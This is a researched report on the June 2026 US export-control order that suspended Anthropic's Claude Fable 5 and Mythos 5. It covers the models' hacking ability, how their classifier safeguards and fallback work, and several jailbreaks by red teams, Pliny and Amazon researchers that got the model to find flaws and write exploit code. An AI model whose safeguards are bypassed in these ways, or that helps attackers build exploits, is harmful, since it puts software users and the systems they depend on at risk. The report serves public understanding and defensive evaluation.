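# The US export control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

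## The models, Anthropic's standing in Washington, and how export controls work

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar every foreign national, anywhere in the world, from two models it had launched three days earlier: Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which was reserved for vetted organisations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

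### One model, two releases

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the launch. They share one set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The safeguards determine who may use each version. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with filters that keep it from helping with hacking and with most of biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking filters, and at launch only members of Project Glasswing could use it for security work. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving vetted organisations access to Mythos models so that they can find and fix software flaws before attackers find them.

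Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never triggered a filter. In those sessions, the public version performed about as well as Mythos 5.

Both models belong to what Anthropic calls the Mythos class, a tier above its Opus models. The first of the class, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026. Anthropic withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software's makers never intended, such as giving a stranger control of a machine. Mythos 5 is somewhat better still. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model received a set of crashes in Firefox 147 and had to turn one of them into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8%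 for Opus 4.8, until then the strongest Claude model on general release. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so these rates don't measure the odds of breaking into a real person's Firefox, but they are still strong evidence of a large gap in ability between the two classes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. The model took over one simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. It did not complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had done in three of ten attempts. The institute judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it had initial access. The institute noted that the simulations had no human defenders.

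A much more alarming claim became public on 11 June, the day before the order. Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, had told him in a briefing that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. The NSA has issued no statement, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The claim therefore rests on one senator's account of a private conversation, and it concerns a test rather than a real intrusion. It still gives some idea of what officials were telling each other that week.

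### Safeguards, and what testers managed to do to them

Filtering out hacking requests is difficult because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. An engineer who maintains a piece of code and a thief may use identical words to ask for its weak points. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block nearly all such requests and accept the complaints.

Fable 5's safeguards are mainly classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs and block whatever they classify as dangerous. The protection against hacking has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious then goes to a second, separately trained language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, Opus 4.8 then answers in Fable 5's place, and the user sees a notice. Other classifiers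 cover biology and chemistry, distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) and work on building frontier AI models.

Anthropic deliberately set the hacking classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. The margin annoys users, but it means that someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually obtain something harmless.

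A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. A universal jailbreak lets the user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else, and its user may have to start again for the next task. The mildest jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin. The distinction matters because the government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic's whole defence was that the jailbreak was minor.

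Anthropic's main claim on 9 June was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It cited more than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Details in the System Card make that figure less impressive. The 1,000 hours, or roughly 100,000 attempts, were spent attacking Opus 4.8 with filters very similar to Fable 5's. They produced two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. A separate, private contest against Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Real attackers would also automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface and rewind a conversation after a block to try another route, but participants in the bounty could do neither.

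Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its own automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training against harmful requests. The attacker could rewind the conversation and had up to 400 turns to coax the target model into completing a short hacking task. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. This is probably the best single measure of how much stronger the new filters were, although many of the tasks were simple.

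AISI's testers got further. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days they extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools and acts on its own. On these tasks the model sometimes took several malicious steps in a row, but the testers could not reliably get it to complete an operation. They were still improving the attack when Anthropic launched Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, took five days to adapt an older jailbreak to the launch safeguards. It then used that jailbreak to get Opus 4.8, running behind filters like Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to extract ransomware from the same kind of set-up and failed. The US government also took part in testing before launch, according to Anthropic's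 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

All this fits Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks slow and expensive. The company warned in the launch announcement that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", and said in the System Card that it expected the filters to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It relied on quickly detecting any attacks that got through. It began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that its staff could spot new attacks and respond.

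On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. One week later it announced that its safeguards were good enough and released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in under three months Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. One innocent explanation is that the company had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch and may have been cautious in what it promised on 2 June. But an official who had read the first announcement had some reason to be surprised by the second.

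### Anthropic and the Trump administration

Anthropic's relations with the administration were poor long before it had a model that could break into computer systems. The company had lobbied against the administration's efforts to override state AI laws (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and at one time the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" by "fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into accepting rules that would suit Anthropic.

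A dispute over a Pentagon contract made Anthropic's relations with the administration much worse. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (Fortune, 2026), the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted written exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side gave way, and the administration then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before put on a US business. The label barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and barred contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* dates the label to February 2026. Anthropic challenged it in court, and the case was still running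 when Fable 5 came out.

The two sides resumed contact in April over Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic coordinated with national security agencies. Glasswing began with 12 partners, all American technology or financial firms whose systems matter to national infrastructure, and Anthropic soon added about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic said it set aside up to $100 million in free usage for the work. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), dated 20 April, relays an Axios report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon, whose label was still in effect.

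Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos, largely out of concern that attacks using the model could harm the financial system. Anthropic says it worked through the spring with the Treasury, two White House offices, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. They discussed the approach that President Trump adopted in an executive order on AI security on 2 June.

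Glasswing's membership then became a problem. Foreign governments and companies had been pressing for access to Mythos to check their own software, and on 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. This brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But the Washington Post reported a disagreement over who was on the list. According to its account, as summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add some weeks earlier, and officials had approved it. Anthropic later told them that roughly 50 others already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials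 suspected of ties to China.

The Post's two groups total about 161, but Anthropic announced 150. Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot tell what accounts for the difference.

WIRED later identified the telecoms company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom has denied any link with China. Its parent, SK Group, has large business interests there and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. These ties alone are weak evidence of a security risk, but officials may have known more than they made public.

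The officials' reaction matters most for the events of 12 June. They considered export controls on Anthropic at the time but held off once SK Telecom had lost its access, according to Duncan (2026), *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, in the Washington Post. Herrera and Nolan, who also draw on the Post's reporting, add that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. If that is right, officials had chosen export controls as their tool before Amazon's researchers used the new model.

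The Post's report warrants some caution because it relied on unnamed officials and because the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also the executive chairman of Amazon, a connection that the Post disclosed and Gizmodo emphasized. However, someone close to Anthropic confirmed to Fortune the central fact that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecoms company and that Anthropic had complied.

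### How export controls work

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Most American exports do not need one. For civilian items that also have military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports do. BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets out its rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export may need a licence because the item is on BIS's control list, or because of who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to do. For example, a machine tool that anyone may ship to a car factory without a licence can need one if the customer makes missiles. A company that exports without a required licence risks civil and criminal penalties.

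The EAR cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology includes the information someone would need to develop or use a controlled item. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. For example, if an engineer from India works in California on a temporary visa and a colleague shows her the design of a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to India. The colleague needs a licence to show her the design if sending it to India would require one. The term "foreign person" broadly excludes permanent residents and certain protected people such as refugees, and it includes organisations set up under foreign law.

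This is serious for an AI company because many of its researchers are foreign. Rozenshtein observes that even a control on weights alone, which would barely affect the public, could prevent a company's own staff from accessing the model they are trying to repair.

BIS ordinarily introduces a new licence requirement by publishing a rule. In the full process, it proposes the rule, takes comments and issues a final text, which then applies to everyone who exports the item. BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, named after the wording of the regulations, under which a company needs a licence once BIS has informed it that it does. The letter goes privately to one company and covers only the transactions it describes. It takes effect at once, without a proposal or comment period.

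The letters are attractive because they are fast, but outsiders can't see the reasoning or tell whether it would also apply to a competitor. Commerce does not publish the letters, so outsiders generally learn of one only if the recipient discloses it or somebody leaks it.

Before June 2026, Commerce used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to customers in China. According to Just Security, a letter would usually name specific customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and broader public restrictions often followed. So a letter typically restricted sales of a physical product to known buyers until a broader rule was ready.

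AI models had only a brief history under the EAR. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of certain models on the control list alongside new limits on chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Even that rule would not have covered most of what Anthropic sells, because customers send requests to a model on servers Anthropic controls and receive text, not the weights. It is far from settled whether using a model this way counts as an export.

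Fable 5 faced no export restrictions when it went on sale on 9 June. The executive order that Trump had signed a week earlier ruled out mandatory government licensing of AI releases, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out.

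## The security report behind the order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, discovered the jailbreak that prompted the order. They got Fable 5 to find several security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On the public evidence, this was a minor bypass of the model's filters. But few outsiders have read Amazon's report, and nobody has shown publicly how much further the same method could have gone.

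### Which jailbreak alarmed the government

By 12 June three parties had said they could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and early press accounts disagreed about which of them had prompted the order. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* linked it to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June by Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user known for breaking AI models' safeguards. Pliny claimed to have got useful information out of Fable 5 on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SiliconANGLE relayed a different theory, that AISI's work towards a universal jailbreak had prompted the order. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who attack models to test them), had announced "substantial progress" on 9 June.

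The security report probably came from Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that the company called officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model. The Wall Street Journal gave a similar account. GeekWire relayed the Journal's account, as did The Next Web's 13 June follow-up, *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026).

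These stories rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people, but both sides of the dispute later confirmed the outline. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report. David Sacks, defending the administration, said the warning had come from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. That description fits Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models to cloud customers, much better than it fits Pliny, an anonymous jailbreaker on X. The Next Web's first story gave no evidence connecting Pliny's post to the order except the dates.

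Pliny's claim was also weaker than it first appeared. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic examined the posted examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5. They may have come from Opus 4.8, the fallback for blocked requests. Anthropic said the remaining examples contained only general, public information. It added that Pliny had overcome the model's trained reluctance to answer, which does not disable the classifiers because they are separate systems. Outsiders can't easily check which model wrote a particular answer, so this rebuttal depends mostly on trusting Anthropic.

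Amazon has said little. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. When Fable 5 returned, Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections. Herzog did not describe the finding.

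It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Even without such a request, Amazon had reason to test it, as a seller of Anthropic's models and a member of Glasswing. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with officials.

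Axios also reported that at least five other companies called officials on 11 and 12 June. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that researchers at several companies had jailbroken Fable 5. This may be an overstatement, because Axios did not say that the other callers had jailbreaks of their own, and Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government had received only one jailbreak.

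### What the researchers got Fable 5 to do

The fullest public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with flaws already listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but the researchers found a way around the refusal. They then took several steps by hand to turn the model's output into test scripts.

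Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, but Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, was also able to discuss its contents. He told the Wall Street Journal that it showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs. Morris called the results "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", as GeekWire relayed.

As Moussouris describes the test material, somebody already knew about every flaw in it. Finding such flaws is much easier than finding ones that human experts had missed for decades, which is what made Mythos Preview famous. For the catalogued flaws, the answers may even have been in the model's training data. The planted flaws avoid that problem, but there is no public information about how subtle they were.

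Anthropic's account changed between its two statements. On 12 June it described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention exploit code. On 30 June it wrote that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and had produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The first statement made the finding look milder than it was, because it left out the part most likely to worry an official. Anthropic wrote that statement in a hurry and reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government before making the second, but it had already read the report it believed was behind the order when it wrote the first.

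Moussouris's description suggests a partial explanation. She wrote of scripts that test whether a repair works, and a common way to do this is to attempt the attack and check that it fails. A defender may see such a script as a routine test, while an official may see it as an exploit. Anthropic's "demonstration" may have been one of these scripts, though neither account establishes this.

### How other models did on the same tasks

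Anthropic's main evidence that the finding was minor is a set of comparisons it published on 30 June. It gave the tasks from Amazon's report to weaker models to see whether they could match Fable 5. Many could find the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the single exploit demonstration. They were those three, GPT-5.4, and four older or smaller Claude models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which is from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

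If these results are right, the reported outputs gave an attacker nothing that other models did not already offer. Anthropic later used the Log4Shell flaw to illustrate the same reasoning, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A model that found Log4Shell before its public disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing new because ordinary scanning tools find it too.

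However, Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It did not say how many attempts each model needed or how often each succeeded. It said that "many" weaker models found the vulnerabilities and that "every model we tested" produced the demonstration, so some of the smaller models may have missed some of the flaws. Researchers from CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This supports Anthropic's case, but it concerns the filters in general and does not confirm the comparisons.

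A more serious limitation is that the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers had already got Fable 5 to produce. Officials also had reason to care about what else the same method might produce. Two models that both find an easy flaw can still differ widely on a hard task, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's Firefox test. If Amazon's method had worked on hard tasks like that one, it would hardly matter that Haiku 4.5 could do the easy ones. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, which suggests that officials feared it was not.

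Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. Nothing public contradicts this, but Anthropic did not describe any attempt to try the technique on harder tasks, so it is difficult to know how far to rely on its reply.

Security professionals outside the company backed its narrower claim. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and about 100 people had signed it by 15 June. The letter listed GPT-5.5, recent Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi as able to review code in much the same way. It came two weeks before Anthropic published its tests, so the signatories were not simply repeating them. The letter is good evidence about what working defenders already do with other models. It is weak evidence about what Amazon found, because Moussouris acknowledged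 that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

The letter's signatories also went too far when they wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. Anthropic said in its 30 June post that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model, and the Firefox figures support Anthropic.

Weaker models can also help attackers. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan about a demonstration in which a less capable Claude model helped "completely ransomware a machine". One vendor's demonstration proves little about how often this works, but it illustrates what attackers could do without Fable 5.

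### The safety margin and the grades of jailbreak

The safety margin in Anthropic's hacking classifiers helps to show how serious Amazon's finding was. The classifiers allow clearly harmless work and block clearly harmful work, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block requests to look for vulnerabilities, which is Anthropic's example of ambiguous work that could help either a defender or an attacker.

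The safety margin lies between ambiguous work and clearly harmless work, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak unlocks only work in the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous work. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one clearly dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because it limits the attacker so much. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks.

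By every public account, the Amazon finding was not a universal jailbreak. Anthropic classed it as minor, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June. This is probably right, but the finding fits the category less well than the company implied. Anthropic's own example of ambiguous work is finding vulnerabilities, which is what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers, and the exploit demonstration went further. Anthropic called the behaviour "a borderline case" for its safeguards. It would be fair to place the finding at the upper end of minor, close to the boundary with narrow harmful jailbreaks. It still counts as minor because there is evidence that other models could do the same work.

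The categories also leave out how easily other people could copy a jailbreak. CNAS proposed judging jailbreaks on this, as well as on their breadth, the danger of what they unlock, and whether they work in long tasks or only in single answers. Amazon's finding looks worst on ease of copying. Kahn described the technique as simple, and a simple technique can spread quickly even if each user gains little. Anthropic's later draft severity scale also includes ease of copying.

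What counts as a jailbreak depends partly on which requests a company chooses to block. Opus 4.8 would have found the same flaws without a bypass, so nobody would have written a report about it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic later adjusted the model's biology filters to block far fewer harmless requests. After a change like that, some answers that once required a jailbreak no longer do, although the model's abilities are the same. A report that someone has jailbroken a cautious model is therefore weak evidence of danger unless readers know what the model produced.

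### Defensive work or a cyberweapon

*‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026), published the day after the order, reported that Moussouris did not accept that Amazon had found a jailbreak. She argued that Fable 5 had done the everyday work of defenders, who find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and that no developer could remove this ability without making its model worse at protecting software. The same would apply to any capable model, including foreign ones that US export controls do not cover.

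Her evidence is the best either side offered in public. She had read the report and described its methods in enough detail for others to argue with her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

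Her argument has a gap, because work meant for defence can still help attackers. Kahn pointed out that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in code, and Moussouris's case is really that defenders benefit more. That seems likely for flaws that many models can already find, but it is much less clear for the hardest flaws, where Fable 5 might give attackers something new. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Anthropic later trained a classifier to block it, but the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, which is close to the drawback she had warned about.

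In a post on X on 13 June, Sacks wrote that the jailbreak had got through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

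Given why Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, a bypass that opened up all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities would have been an emergency. But Sacks offered no evidence that Amazon's bypass did this. He said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it was second-hand. Sources who described the report to Axios made a weaker claim, that Amazon's researchers had reached "portions" of Mythos, and the dispute is about whether those portions were dangerous.

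The comparison tests are important because of the administration's own standard. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By that standard, a bypass of Fable 5 should matter when it unlocks something other models cannot do, and the public record of Amazon's finding shows no such capability. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, but that model was still publicly available in June.

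Sacks could have made a stronger case with AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5. The jailbreak was unreliable on longer tasks, but it went further towards real misuse than anything known from Amazon's report. Anthropic had disclosed it at launch, three days before the order. But officials pointed to Amazon's finding in press accounts of the decision.

### The suspicion about China

The reporting does not support a far more serious allegation in some reports, that a group linked to China was already exploiting the weakness. On 13 June, Albergotti cited one unnamed person in Semafor who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. The next day, Nolan summarised the story in Fortune as a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak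 Amazon discovered, but the updated Semafor story does not contain that claim.

The two versions describe different problems. A group with access to Mythos would not need to get around Fable 5's filters. If the suspicion was correct, the failure lay in how Anthropic or one of its partners controlled access to Mythos, and stronger filters on Fable 5 would not have fixed it.

Officials had some grounds for concern about access. Unauthorised outsiders had gained access to Mythos in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. The White House had also asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom only days before the order. Albergotti's source may have been describing that episode, though nobody has confirmed it. SK Telecom itself earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.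 A person close to Anthropic told WIRED that SK Telecom's access and Amazon's finding were separate issues, according to AI News' repost of the WIRED story, *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026).

Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. If officials believed a Chinese group was using the bypass, it is hard to see why they would not tell the company they were asking to fix it, though they may have kept quiet to protect an intelligence source.

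## From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown, 11 and 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline about a day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned a jailbreak on a call with the White House. Documents support very few of the steps in between. Journalists have seen the Commerce Department's letter, which is the subject of Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), and Anthropic published the time it arrived, to the minute. David Sacks gave an account of the talks under his own name, but it was secondhand. Almost everything else comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic or Amazon, most of whom had some interest in blaming someone else.

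The sequence below fits the reports best. Times are Eastern, three hours ahead of Anthropic's home city of San Francisco.

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Andy Jassy raises the jailbreak with White House officials and with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Unnamed people familiar with Amazon; unnamed officials |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | Amazon shares its report, and at least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources |
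| Hour unknown | White House officials meet, and researchers start testing Amazon's claims | Unnamed sources |
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed source on Anthropic's side |
| Friday afternoon | Officials press for a fix or a withdrawal, and Dario Amodei argues that the finding is minor | Sacks by name, second-hand; unnamed people on both sides |
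| Before the letter | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phones Amodei to say it is coming | Unnamed US official |
| 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | Anthropic's published statement; copies of the letter |
| Friday evening | Amodei phones Lutnick back | Unnamed US official |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Anthropic announced the shutdown that night; the hour comes from press reports |

### Thursday's warnings

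Jassy seems to have raised the matter largely by chance. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he was on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else when he brought up what his researchers had found. The officials urged him to tell Bessent directly, and he did so the same day. Accounts differ slightly. A source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said Bessent heard first. Sy and Hudgins, in a report for PBS News Hour, dated the warning to Friday, while most of the detailed accounts say Thursday.

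According to the same two people, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. If so, the government acted against one company after a warning about the whole industry. But people close to Amazon had a reason to stress this part, because by the time they spoke to Fortune, Amazon's engineers were joking that their employer had "snitched" on a company it partly owns.

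Much less is known about the other callers. Axios did not name them or say what they told officials. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. That would be far worse than anything in the public descriptions of Amazon's finding, and FOX gave no details to support it. If the five companies had each broken the safeguards independently, that would be strong evidence of a serious flaw, but if their executives were passing on the same story, their calls would add almost nothing. Nobody outside the government can currently tell which happened.

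Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, responded by calling top White House officials together, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Security researchers began testing Amazon's claims around this time, according to a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*. A US official later confirmed to Axios that the government had run its own tests.

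The government has not published the results. The testers had less than a day between Amazon's report on Thursday evening and the 1 p.m. call to Anthropic. That was enough time to confirm that Amazon's prompts worked, but probably not to find out how much further the method could go, which is what officials most needed to know. The UK's AI Security Institute had needed about two days to extend its own jailbreak of Fable 5 from single questions to longer tasks.

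### The 90-minute deadline

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited a "national security threat" without saying what it was, and gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down. That deadline expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter came. The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from the letter, but this looks like a mistake, because Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls.

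The order did not follow automatically when the deadline passed. Officials and Amodei talked by phone, and Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak. On one call, Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report relayed by Nolan.

The two sides disagree about how quickly Amodei came to the phone. An official told FOX Business that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Neither side has released phone records, which could settle the question.

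President Trump approved the export controls despite worrying that they would hinder innovation, according to a senior White House official quoted by the Journal. Lutnick then called Amodei at Trump's direction. On the call, Lutnick said that the problem needed fixing fast and that a letter imposing sweeping controls was on its way, a US official told Axios.

### Two accounts of why the talks failed

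Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or pause access, that Amodei refused, and that export controls were a last resort. Sacks gave this account publicly on 13 June, writing that the administration had acted "reluctantly", as Tom's Hardware reported. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's opening position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing.

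People close to Anthropic say the company never refused to fix anything. By their account, the first call consisted only of a demand to pull the model within 90 minutes, with no details to respond to, and nobody had previously suggested that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. They add that the government had known about the release and raised no objection.

These accounts agree on more than the angry quotations suggest. In both, officials asked Anthropic on Friday to take the models down, Anthropic left them up until the letter came, and Amodei argued that the finding was minor. An official could easily take that argument as a refusal, while Amodei could see it as the start of a technical discussion. The real conflict is over whether Anthropic offered to do anything in the meantime, and there is no public record of an offer or of a flat refusal.

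They also differ on what officials asked for. Sacks and the officials quoted in the Journal describe a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model, while Anthropic's sources describe only a demand for withdrawal. On either account, Anthropic could comply by 2:30 p.m. only by switching the models off, since nobody could train, test and deploy a new safeguard in 90 minutes. But officials were still talking to Anthropic after 2:30, and one source told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access", so a voluntary pause of a few days might well have been enough to avoid the order.

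The timing of the first contact is harder to reconcile. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours "early Friday" trying to persuade Anthropic, but Anthropic's sources describe the 1 p.m. call as the first. The time difference may explain this, because 1 p.m. in Washington is 10 a.m. in San Francisco. Talks from then until the letter would have lasted a little over four hours, which would also fit the official's account. But if officials called during the Washington morning, Anthropic's sources have left out that earlier contact.

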